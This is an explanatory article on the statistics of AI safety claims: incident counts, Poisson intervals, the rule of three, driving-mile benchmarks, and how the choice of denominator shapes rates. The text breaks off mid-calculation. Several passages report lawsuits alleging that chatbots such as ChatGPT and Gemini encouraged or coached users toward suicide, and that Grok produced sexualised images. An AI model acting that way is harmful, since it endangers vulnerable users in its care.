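# Whether incident counts per user can show that an AI product is safe

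## How a safety claim is built from incidents and users

The incident rate of an AI product is the number of harmful events people attribute to it, divided by some measure of how much people use it. Road safety has long relied on similar rates, such as deaths per mile driven, and people now use them in arguments about AI because chatbots and driver-assistance software have a mass market. A company may point out that a handful of tragedies is tiny compared with hundreds of millions of users. Critics respond by pointing to the tragedies themselves or to their rising number. Researchers have tried to work out what anyone would need to know before either set of figures could show whether a product is safe.

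Both kinds of figure appeared in a public dispute in January 2026. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and the AI company xAI, wrote on X, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." He was reposting a claim by the influencer account DogeDesigner, quoted in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Leading to Deaths?*, that OpenAI's chatbot "has now been linked to 9 deaths tied to its use", five of them alleged suicides. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied within hours. According to NDTV (2026), he wrote that "almost a billion people use it", some of whom may be in very fragile mental states, and that "apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot", Tesla's driver-assistance system.

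DogeDesigner gave no source for the nine deaths, and Forbes could not verify the number (*Musk And Altman Clash Over AI Safety*, 2026). *‘Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT’* (Rahul M, 2026) traces the allegations to lawsuits that accuse the chatbot of worsening mental health crises. OpenAI denies liability and calls the claims unproven. The figure therefore looks like a count of deaths that somebody had publicly blamed on ChatGPT since its release in 2022. Such a count leaves out injuries short of death and any death that no relative, lawyer or journalist connected with the chatbot. It may also include people who would have died anyway. The nine include a murder-suicide, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026), and it is unclear whether that was counted as one event or as at least two deaths.

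Altman's "almost a billion" is a number of people, with no period specified. It doesn't show how often they use ChatGPT or how many of them ever discuss anything that could end in a death. It also doesn't show how many users ChatGPT had over the years in which the nine deaths accumulated. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected from public sources in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

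The number of deaths attributed to Autopilot depends on which crashes are counted. By October 2025, there were 65 reported deaths in crashes involving the system, and investigations or expert testimony had confirmed 54 of them, which fits Altman's "more than 50". The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes from before August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role. These totals differ because they cover different periods and count different things. Altman didn't say how many miles or drivers his figure covered, so it can't be compared with the nine to show which product was more dangerous.

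### The parts of a rate

An incident is an event in which, according to some report, an AI product caused or contributed to harm, under a stated definition. The number of incidents counted is the numerator of the rate, and it can depend heavily on the definition. For example, in September 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that 30 of those suits were new and concerned a single school shooting, at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. The new suits would have more than doubled a count of lawsuits but added at most one to a count of events.

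An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure over a stated period. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". In a published rate, a measure of use, such as users, conversations or miles, stands in for exposure. The number of users can be a poor measure of exposure. A person who opens ChatGPT once a month to convert cups into grams adds one to the number of users but almost nothing to the opportunity for a chatbot to encourage self-harm. The accuracy of a published rate therefore depends on how closely its denominator matches the exposure that matters for the harm in question.

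Public arguments seldom mention the reporting share, which is the fraction of real incidents that enter the count. For harms that surface through the press or the courts, nobody knows this share, and it can change from year to year.

### How ten reports become twenty

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes three things together, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, make the same point with methods borrowed from disease surveillance. As an equation:

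reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting share

When most people ask how dangerous a product is, they want to know the harm per unit of exposure, including harm that nobody reports. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a year, one conversation in a million ends in serious harm, and one in ten of those cases becomes public. There are then 100 real incidents and 10 reports. The next year there are 20 reports. The table shows five of the many ways the number of reports could have doubled. All the numbers are invented.

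| What changed | Conversations | Harm per million conversations | Real incidents | Reporting share | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Use doubled | 200 million | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Each conversation became twice as dangerous | 100 million | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Reporting doubled | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Use quadrupled, danger halved | 400 million | 0.5 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
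| Use quadrupled, reporting halved | 400 million | 1 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

The number of recorded incidents can double without any change in harm to users if a lawsuit or television programme leads twice as many families to come forward. It can also double when use quadruples and the share of incidents reported halves, even though four times as many people are harmed.

The obvious remedy is to divide by use, and it helps, but it removes only one of the three unknowns. Dividing both sides of the equation by exposure gives

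reported incidents ÷ exposure = harm per unit of exposure × reporting share

so a rate computed from public reports is the true rate multiplied by a fraction that is usually unknown. In both of the cases where use quadrupled, the reported rate drops from 10 to 5 per 100 million conversations. In one of them the chatbot became twice as safe. In the other it did not improve, and the public simply heard about fewer of the harms.

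The equation also assumes that every report describes a real, separate incident. This assumption fails for reports of drug side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects these reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers, notes that a consumer and a company can both report the same event, and that publicity and a drug's time on the market influence whether anyone reports. The FDA therefore warns that readers cannot use the number of reports to establish how often a side effect occurs.

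Published totals of AI incidents can lead to the same mistake. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the incident counts of the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field: 149 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that AI is being deployed faster than its safety can be assured. That may be true, but the counts alone do not favour this explanation over others. The number of people using ChatGPT each week grew about sixfold between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, so growth in use alone could produce a rise of this size. Growing press interest in AI could also produce one.

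Tesla's crashes are better documented than the miles its customers drive with driver-assistance systems on. US rules require carmakers to report crashes above a certain severity if such a system was running within about 30 seconds of impact, so the crash count is much more reliable than one drawn from news stories. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) found 826 such crashes for Tesla in the first half of 2026, up from 476 in the same months of 2025. (FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires driver supervision.) But Tesla does not publish independently auditable mileage figures for these systems. Crashes per mile fell only if those miles grew by more than 73%. AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* (2026) gives the same caution. The crash count may also rise as late reports arrive,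 since new filings had already added 139 crashes to an earlier total for May.

### What "safe" may stand for

Someone who calls a product safe because of its incident rate may mean that the rate is below an acceptable limit, that it is lower than an alternative's, that it is falling, or that a catastrophe is very unlikely. These claims need different evidence, so a good case for one may not support another.

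A claim that a rate is acceptable concerns its absolute level, so it requires a limit in the same units and an estimate of the true rate rather than the reported one. US vehicle law states its limit in words, without a number. NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether Autopilot had a defect that created "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety". Suppose a regulator would tolerate five deaths per 100 million users. Nine reported deaths among a billion users is 0.9 per 100 million, which is within the limit. But if only one in ten deaths was reported, the true rate is 9 per 100 million, which is above it. When the count is small, chance also matters, and the claim must rest on the upper bound, which is the highest true rate still compatible with the observed count at a stated confidence level.

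Altman's remark about Autopilot implies a comparison, and Tesla makes one openly. A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office quotes the company's claim of "85% less crashes", which is based on Tesla's own revised methodology, and says that such broad statements suggest rigorous data behind them. A comparison needs a benchmark rate for the alternative that counts the same kinds of harm under similar conditions, with similar reporting on both sides. If one system has 5 reported crashes per million miles and another has 10, but a quarter of the first system's crashes are reported and half of the second's are, both have a true rate of 20. The alternative is harder to identify for chatbots. A person in distress who did not talk to ChatGPT might have called a helpline, used a different chatbot, or spoken to nobody. Mengesha and colleagues therefore say that a full analysis must subtract any harm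 the AI system prevents by displacing something worse.

It is easier to show that an incident rate is falling than to show how high it is. The comparison requires two periods with the same definition of an incident and a roughly constant share of incidents reported. A constant share cancels when the later rate is divided by the earlier one. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues make such a claim. Their index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while their index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by more than 80% over that period. They interpret this as a sign that AI systems are becoming more reliable per unit of use, but note that it does not show the absolute level of risk or the distribution of losses. The number of people harmed each year can also rise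 while the rate falls. In the table, the chatbot whose danger halved still produced twice as many real incidents as before, because use had quadrupled.

Incident rates are less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe, because an event that has never happened adds nothing to the count. Abraham and colleagues describe the stage at which nobody has recorded a given type of incident as "absence of evidence", as distinct from "evidence of absence". To argue that a catastrophe is very unlikely, one has to explain how it could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, and how well those safeguards perform in tests. The frequency of ordinary incidents is a weak guide because frequency and severity can move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues observe that the worst incidents seem to be getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. The whole fall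 in their ratio of incidents to usage happened within those years.

### Harm that accompanies use

An incident rate describes how often harm accompanies the use of a product, but it does not by itself show that the use caused the harm. The FDA accepts reports without proof of causation and notes that a reported event may stem from the disease the drug was meant to treat. Similarly, people may confide in a chatbot because they are already in crisis. If 100 users out of 100 million die by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, the rate is one per million whether the conversations caused all of the deaths or none. Telling these possibilities apart requires, among other things, knowing how often the harm occurs among comparable people who do not use the product (the background rate).

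When a car using driver assistance crashes, the driver may be the cause rather than the system. Tesla says that its system makes driving safer, while some scholars regard partial automation as inherently dangerous because a person must supervise a machine that mostly does not need supervising. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) treats as an open question whether automation or negligent human driving causes deaths in Autopilot crashes. Knowing the number of miles driven would not answer that question. A low incident rate also does not clear a product in a particular case, because a court can find that a chatbot or a car contributed to one death, on the evidence of that death, without knowing how many others there were.

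## What a small or zero count can prove

Elon Musk has defended Grok, xAI's chatbot, with the simplest argument from an incident count, which is that the count is zero. According to Particle's *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides*, a court released the transcript in February 2026 of a deposition Musk gave in September 2025 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok," he said, adding that apparently people had because of ChatGPT. Powered by AI's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying ‘nobody committed suicide because of Grok’* (2026) reports that he was being questioned about a March 2023 open letter in which he had called for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

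The zero may well be right as a count of public allegations. Morgan & Morgan's *Grok Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), a law firm's page that invites families to bring claims, acknowledged in August 2026 that there did not appear to be a widely reported suit alleging that Grok caused a child's suicide. But the zero covers only one kind of harm. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted during the trial that Grok had posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children. Two attorneys general are now suing several of Musk's companies over the chatbot's sexualised images, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Even for suicide, the zero means little until we know how many cases to expect if Grok were as dangerous as ChatGPT, and how likely it would then be to see none by chance.

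### The Poisson model

Suppose that a product causes λ incidents per unit of exposure and that people use it for n units. The expected number of incidents is then μ = λn. The actual number will usually differ from μ, because luck determines which of many small risks turn into harm. If incidents are rare and independent of each other, the actual number follows the Poisson distribution:

probability of exactly k incidents = e^−μ × μ^k ÷ k!

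Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). If μ is 1, the chance is 37% for no incidents, 37% for exactly one, and 26% for two or more. A product that causes one death a year on average will therefore cause no deaths in more than a third of years, even though it is no safer in those years.

The Poisson model requires the rate to stay the same over the period, which is doubtful for software that its maker keeps updating. The total count is still close to Poisson if a few users face much more risk than the rest, as long as each person's risk is small and independent of the others'. The rate is then an average over that mix of users and may not hold for a different mix.

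Deaths and lawsuits are not always independent, because a single event can produce several. One murder-suicide produces two deaths, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting produced 30 lawsuits. Totals of deaths or lawsuits therefore vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, and the intervals below are too narrow for them.

### The rule of three

For a count of zero the formula reduces to e^−λn, which gets smaller as the true rate goes up. A very dangerous product would be unlikely to have a clean record. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, one sets the probability at 5% and solves for λ:

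e^−λn = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

According to the rule of three, after n units of exposure without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one incident would have been more than 95%. The standard medical reference for the rule is Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), an article on how to interpret studies in which nothing went wrong.

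Surgeons face this problem when they have not yet seen a particular complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three for samples of more than 30 patients and ask doctors to remember it when they read of complication rates of zero. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 such patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the risk, or about one patient in 33. Few hospitals would accept a risk that high, but 100 patients without a cardiac arrest are too few to rule it out.

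The "95%" means that if someone calculated such bounds for many products, the true rate would be below the bound at least 95% of the time. At 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n, and at 50% it is 0.7/n. The bound is a poor estimate of the rate itself, since a true rate of zero fits a clean record better.

### Counts of one, five and nine

The same reasoning works when some incidents have occurred. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the expected number of incidents at which the observed count or fewer would have a 2.5% probability. The lower end is the expected number at which the observed count or more would have a 2.5% probability. Dividing both ends by the exposure turns them into rates. The last column of the table, for readers who only want to know how high the rate could be, puts the whole 5% on one side, as the rule of three does.

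| Incidents observed | Exact 95% interval for the expected number | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 15.7 |

When only one incident has been observed, the true rate could be five times the observed rate or one-fortieth of it. Nine incidents narrow that range to a factor of about two in either direction. If the nine deaths that DogeDesigner attributed to ChatGPT were a complete and correct list, and Altman's billion users were the right denominator, the rate would be between 0.4 and 1.7 deaths per 100 million users.

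An interval around a count of nine deaths describes uncertainty about the underlying danger, not about the number of deaths. That danger also determines what will happen to the next billion users. For the same reason, a rise from five incidents one year to nine the next is weak evidence that a product has become more dangerous. If use and danger both stayed the same and 14 incidents fell at random into the two years, the second year would get nine or more of them 21% of the time.

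The commonly taught shortcut of adding and subtracting about twice the square root of the count doesn't work for numbers this small. For one incident, it puts the lower limit below zero. For no incidents, it gives an interval of zero width, as if having no incidents proved that the product was perfectly safe. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article for emergency physicians, notes that the common approximate methods cannot be used when a study finds no adverse events, and that researchers often report no interval in such cases.

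### Two products, one of them without a death

Musk's comparison can be tested on two invented chatbots. Product A has 900 million users and has caused nine deaths, while Product B has 30 million users and has caused none. Both have been on sale for equally long, and the example assumes for now that every death becomes public.

A's observed rate is 1 death per 100 million users. If B were as dangerous as A, we would expect it to cause 0.3 deaths among its 30 million users, and the chance of seeing none would be e^−0.3, or 74%. So zero deaths is the most likely outcome even if B is no safer than A. The chance of seeing none would still be 55% if B were twice as dangerous as A, and 22% if it were five times as dangerous. The rule of three puts the upper bound on B's death rate at 3 ÷ 30 million, or 1 in 10 million, which is ten times A's observed rate.

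The record does count slightly in B's favour. Suppose someone thinks B is equally likely to be completely harmless or as dangerous as A. A harmless product would always have no deaths, while one as dangerous as A would have none 74% of the time. After seeing B's record, this person should raise the probability that B is harmless from 50% to 57%.

B would need about 300 million users without a death before its upper bound fell to A's observed rate. A proper comparison requires slightly more users because A's own rate, based on nine deaths, is also uncertain. If the two products were equally dangerous, each death would be equally likely to occur to any user of either product, and the probability that all nine would occur among A's users would be (900 ÷ (900 + B's users in millions))^9. That probability falls to 5% when B has about 355 million users, nearly twelve times its actual number.

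A single death would reverse the ranking by raising B's observed rate from zero to 3.3 per 100 million, more than three times A's, although B's danger had not changed. Even if B is only as dangerous as A, it has a 26% chance of at least one death. Real counts can change just as abruptly. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, filed a suit alleging that Google's chatbot had coached his son to suicide. A day earlier, someone could still have praised Gemini for having no such case.

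Grok has more users than the invented B. SpaceX, which now runs it, told investors that about 117 million people a month were using its AI features at the end of March 2026. Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* compares this with more than 900 million people a week for ChatGPT. If nine deaths were the right number for ChatGPT and the two user counts were comparable, we would expect 1.2 deaths among Grok's users at ChatGPT's rate, with a 31% chance of seeing none. But a monthly count includes people who used it only once. If only half of Grok's monthly users came back in a given week, the expected number would be 0.6 and the chance of seeing none would be 56%. Grok's users may also rely on it less, since Fortune (2026) found that 1.6% of them pay for it, compared with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. These figures are crude, and Musk testified six months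 before the date of the user count, but they suggest that his count of zero could easily occur even if the two chatbots were equally dangerous.

### Adding what people already know

The rule of three uses only the count. People usually know more than that about a new product, such as how similar products have performed, and Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The analyst states in advance how plausible each possible rate is (the prior), then updates these plausibilities with the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for doing this openly whenever an event has not yet happened, because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

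Suppose a researcher who has studied other chatbots expects product B's rate to be around 1 death per 100 million users, with higher rates steadily less plausible. If this prior is an exponential distribution, which keeps the arithmetic simple, it is equivalent to a record of 100 million users without a death. Adding B's own 30 million makes 130 million, so the researcher can be 95% sure that the rate is below 3 ÷ 130 million, or 2.3 per 100 million.

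That is much more reassuring than the rule of three's 10 per 100 million, but B's record contributed very little to it. The researcher's limit was already 3 per 100 million before anyone had used B. The improvement depends on assuming that B resembles other chatbots, so a critic who doubts this can reject all of it.

The paper warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. For B, a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives a 95% upper limit of 10 per 100 million, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 6.4. The paper also objects to using the upper limit as a cautious estimate in later decisions, because this can backfire. Someone who took 10 per 100 million as B's actual rate would conclude that B was ten times as dangerous as A and might move B's users to A, even though B's record contains no deaths.

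### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Its benchmark was the American traffic death rate of 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

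Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. For zero deaths over that distance, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were not worse than people. To show that they are better, one has to distinguish two rates that may be close together, and some deaths will almost certainly occur along the way. Kalra and Paddock use this formula, in which λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate:

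miles needed = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))²

In the formula, 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to 80% power, meaning that a fleet that really is safer by the assumed amount will pass the test four times out of five. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the miles needed. It takes about 11 billion miles to prove that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, and 215 billion to prove that it is 5% safer.

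| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no incident on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

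The table also shows why companies often cite crashes or injuries instead of deaths. Crashes and injuries are common enough for a fleet to collect meaningful numbers within a few years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven far more than the test fleets of 2016. But a lower crash rate proves a lower death rate only if the two rates rise and fall together, and a new kind of driver might well have fewer crashes but an unusually high share of fatal ones.

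*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the RAND calculation, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes limits for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The objection makes little difference to RAND's best-known figures. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would cause about 99 deaths in 11 billion miles, and the normal approximation is good for a number that large. The objection matters more for a fleet with a death rate 90% below the human one. The RAND formula gives about 70 million miles for that fleet, which must be wrong, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 435 million, so a 90% improvement can be proved in far fewer miles than a 20% one. Counting fatal crashes also suits the Poisson model better than counting deaths, because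 one crash can kill several people.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the RAND report's argument as a straightforward piece of classical statistics. He was replying to a member of a mailing list on system safety, who complained in December 2025 that the report had put numbers into a basic formula on simplistic assumptions. The argument concerns what a period without accidents can show if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strigini considers its conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence of safety is distance driven without an accident. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend adding other evidence, such as simulations and tests of particular scenarios.

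They also call their totals optimistic, because they treat the human death rate as exactly known and fixed. But the rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. A fleet that needs decades to beat the 2013 rate may by then be less safe than human drivers.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Chatbots have an advantage over cars here because hundreds of millions of people use them every week. That much use can make a company's intervals very narrow, but it reduces only random error. All the intervals so far assume that every incident is counted.

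Suppose that a chatbot really causes 20 incidents per 100 million conversations and that the reporting share is 5%. If each incident has the same independent chance of becoming public, the number of reports also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean one-twentieth as large. The table uses these invented figures to show what an observer would typically calculate from the reports as use grows.

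| Conversations | Real incidents | Reports | 95% interval from the reports, per 100 million | True rate, per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million | 180 | 9 | 0.46 to 1.90 | 20 |
| 9 billion | 1,800 | 90 | 0.80 to 1.23 | 20 |
| 90 billion | 18,000 | 900 | 0.94 to 1.07 | 20 |

With a hundred times as much use, the observer has 900 reports instead of nine, and the interval is about ten times narrower. But it narrows around 1 per 100 million, which is still twenty times too low. Incidents that people wrongly blame on the product raise the estimate, and more data doesn't remove that error either.

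For a count of zero, the upper bound corrected for the reporting share is 3 ÷ (reporting share × n). Product B had no reported deaths among 30 million users, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 10 million if every death became public. If only 5% did, the upper bound rises to 1 in 500,000, or up to 60 deaths among B's users.

The share of deaths that become public may also differ between the two products, for instance because lawyers and journalists pay more attention to the market leader. Suppose B has the same true death rate as A, but all of A's deaths become public and only half of B's do. The expected number of reported deaths for B would then be 0.15, with an 86% chance of none.

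## Choosing the denominator and the time window

The comparison of Products A and B divided deaths by users. Dividing by conversations or hours of use might have changed the ranking. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls the lack of a good measure of use the biggest unsolved measurement problem in the field. He argues that a count of harms cannot be interpreted without knowing how many opportunities for harm there were, and that outside driving hardly anyone records them. A rate for deepfakes could use the number of synthetic files people generate, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake could do damage. All three numbers would be guesses, because no registry tracks the use of generative AI.

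Santoro overstates this a little, since ten confirmed deaths show that at least ten people died. Tesla's missing mileage figures also weaken his claim that the problem largely doesn't exist for cars. But he is right that for most AI products the person computing a rate has to choose what to divide by, and that the choice can change the answer enormously.

### One product, eight rates

Suppose a chatbot causes 100 serious incidents in a year. It has 100 million users in a typical month, who have 20 billion conversations with it over the year. Two million of these users go through a crisis in which a bad answer could do serious harm. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

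| Denominator | Amount | One incident per | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 250 million | 2.5 million accounts | How many sign-ups end in harm? |
| Monthly active users | 100 million | 1 million users | How likely is harm to a typical user, including occasional ones? |
| Weekly active users | 60 million | 600,000 users | How likely is harm to a regular user? |
| Hours of use | 1 billion | 10 million hours | How risky is an hour with the product? |
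| Conversations | 20 billion | 200 million conversations | How often does a conversation end in harm? |
| Messages | 160 billion | 1.6 billion messages | How often does a single exchange do harm? |
| Decisions influenced | 500 million | 5 million decisions | How often does acting on the advice end badly? |
| At-risk users | 2 million | 20,000 users | How dangerous is it for someone in crisis? |

All eight rates are arithmetically correct, and the highest is 80,000 times the lowest. A company could truthfully advertise one incident per 200 million conversations while a psychiatrist warned patients about one per 20,000.

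Registered accounts are the easiest denominator to inflate, because the total keeps growing even if people stop using the product, and one person can open several accounts. Epidemiologists face this problem when participants drop out of a study. *Measures of Risk*, a training lesson for field epidemiologists, gives the example of 2,100 women followed for up to four years, 16 of whom developed heart disease during that time. Calculating the rate as if all 2,100 had stayed for four years gives 1.9 cases per 1,000 women per year. Using only the time each woman was under observation gives 2.5, because the women who left no longer count as healthy for the remaining years.

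Active users are a better measure, but "active" must be defined over a period, such as a week or a month. A monthly count is larger than a weekly one and so gives a lower incident rate. Companies differ in which count they publish. The figures Mengesha and colleagues collected are weekly for ChatGPT and monthly for Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. BNN Bloomberg's headline *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives no period.

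Dividing incidents by messages instead of users makes a product's incident rate look far lower. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is about 26 messages each, so the weekly rate per message is about 26 times lower than the rate per user. Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, so a million messages at the end of their study represented a different mix of risks from a million at the start.

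Rates per message or per conversation have a more serious flaw if the harm comes from heavy use. In several of the suicides that led to lawsuits, the person had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Someone who sends 5,000 messages before dying adds one to the numerator and 5,000 to the denominator. If a redesign led everyone to send twice as many messages and deaths rose by half, the rate per message would fall by a quarter.

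Some harms should be measured by counting items. Facebook (2019) argued that content does harm by being seen, and that a few posts spread very widely while others are not seen by anyone. Its measure of the prevalence of harmful posts therefore took into account how often people saw them.

Hours are a suitable denominator for harms that can happen at any moment during exposure. *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring* (2026) measured hospital falls per hour. Its main analysis covered 40 falls over 5,121 patient-hours in bed and 321 in chairs. If the falls had been split evenly between beds and chairs, the hourly fall rate would have been about 16 times as high in chairs, and a rate per patient would have hidden this difference. But in a rate per hour, ten people using a chatbot for one hour each count the same as one person using it for ten hours. *Measures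 of Risk* warns that this assumption of equivalence often fails when risk builds up over time.

The number of at-risk users comes closest to what epidemiologists recommend. In the lesson's example, ovarian cancer, the denominator should include only women, and ideally only women who still have ovaries. It is much less clear which chatbot users are at risk. If the company counted everyone who mentioned feeling low, the denominator might grow from two million to ten million, and the rate would fall from 1 per 20,000 to 1 per 100,000. The rate of 1 per 20,000 also assumes that all 100 incidents happened to people in crisis. And if the chatbot itself drives people into crisis, the denominator grows along with the harm, so twice as many users in crisis and twice as many incidents would still give a rate of 1 per 20,000.

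### Decisions, and the three clinical denominators

Many AI systems do harm through decisions that people make with their help. Santoro gives the example of hiring, citing an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. The number of companies is a poor measure of exposure, which depends on how many hiring decisions the software shapes. Employers don't have to disclose how many it does.

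One proposal for medicine has three possible denominators. The narrowest is the model inference, meaning any single output of the system, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it. The next is the AI-assisted clinical decision, a documented case in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is the patient encounter involving AI, meaning any visit or stay during which a system was running, even if it did nothing important.

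A hospital where AI contributes to ten serious injuries in a year might have 50,000 patient encounters involving AI, 200,000 AI-assisted decisions and 15 million inferences. Its injury rate would then be 1 per 5,000 encounters, 1 per 20,000 decisions or 1 per 1.5 million inferences. Santoro adds that each choice of denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per inference seems to describe the model, while a rate per encounter describes the whole hospital, including how its staff use the model.

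The decision is usually the most useful of the three denominators for studying harmful advice, because a score can mislead only someone who reads it. It works less well for failures to warn. If a system misses an infection, the clinician has no recommendation to respond to, so a count of decisions leaves out the case even though the patient was harmed. A count of inferences would include it.

Most electronic health records don't yet mark which decisions involved AI, so the denominator is missing. Santoro thinks better logging could solve this, though it wouldn't settle causation. The numerator is missing too. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, an expert describing Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, says there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event.

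### An average that hides teenagers

Suppose that the invented chatbot doubles its users in a year, and that all the new users are adults.

| | Users, year 1 | Incidents | Per million | Users, year 2 | Incidents | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 20 million | 60 | 3.0 | 20 million | 110 | 5.5 |
| Adults | 80 million | 40 | 0.5 | 180 million | 90 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | 100 million | 100 | 1.0 | 200 million | 200 | 1.0 |

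The overall rate stays at one per million even though the risk to teenagers nearly doubles and the risk to adults doesn't fall. The product gained 100 million users who were at little risk, which kept the average from rising.

Something similar could happen with real chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the widely reported suicides involving chatbots concern teenagers, but their estimate does not separate conversations by the user's age. They name this as a weakness and suggest analyzing teenagers and character-based services separately. ChatGPT's user base has also been changing. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* reports that its growth by 2025 depended heavily on new sign-ups, rather than on existing users sending more messages.

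Santoro wants medical rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. In an interview with Imminent, he describes software that predicted which patients would miss appointments and double-booked their slots. The predictions were accurate, but the software gave Black patients the worst appointment times, which a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have missed.

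Breaking a rate down by group leaves fewer incidents in each group. The teenagers' increase from 60 to 110 is too large to be chance, but many groups will have only a handful of incidents, so a change in their rates could be. Someone who checks 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold should expect one to look worse by luck alone. A result is more convincing if the group was named in advance, for a reason such as the ages of the people in earlier cases.

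### From a week to a year

Companies tend to measure how many users show signs of distress in a given week, as OpenAI does for suicidal planning. People often want to know how many are affected in a year, which no one can calculate from the weekly figure alone.

Suppose that 0.1% of a chatbot's 100 million users show a condition in any given week, which is 100,000 people. If they are the same people every week, the share over the year is also 0.1%. If each week is an independent draw, so that having the condition one week makes it no more likely the next, a user's chance of avoiding it all year is 0.999 multiplied by itself 52 times:

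share affected in a year = 1 − 0.999^52 ≈ 5.1%

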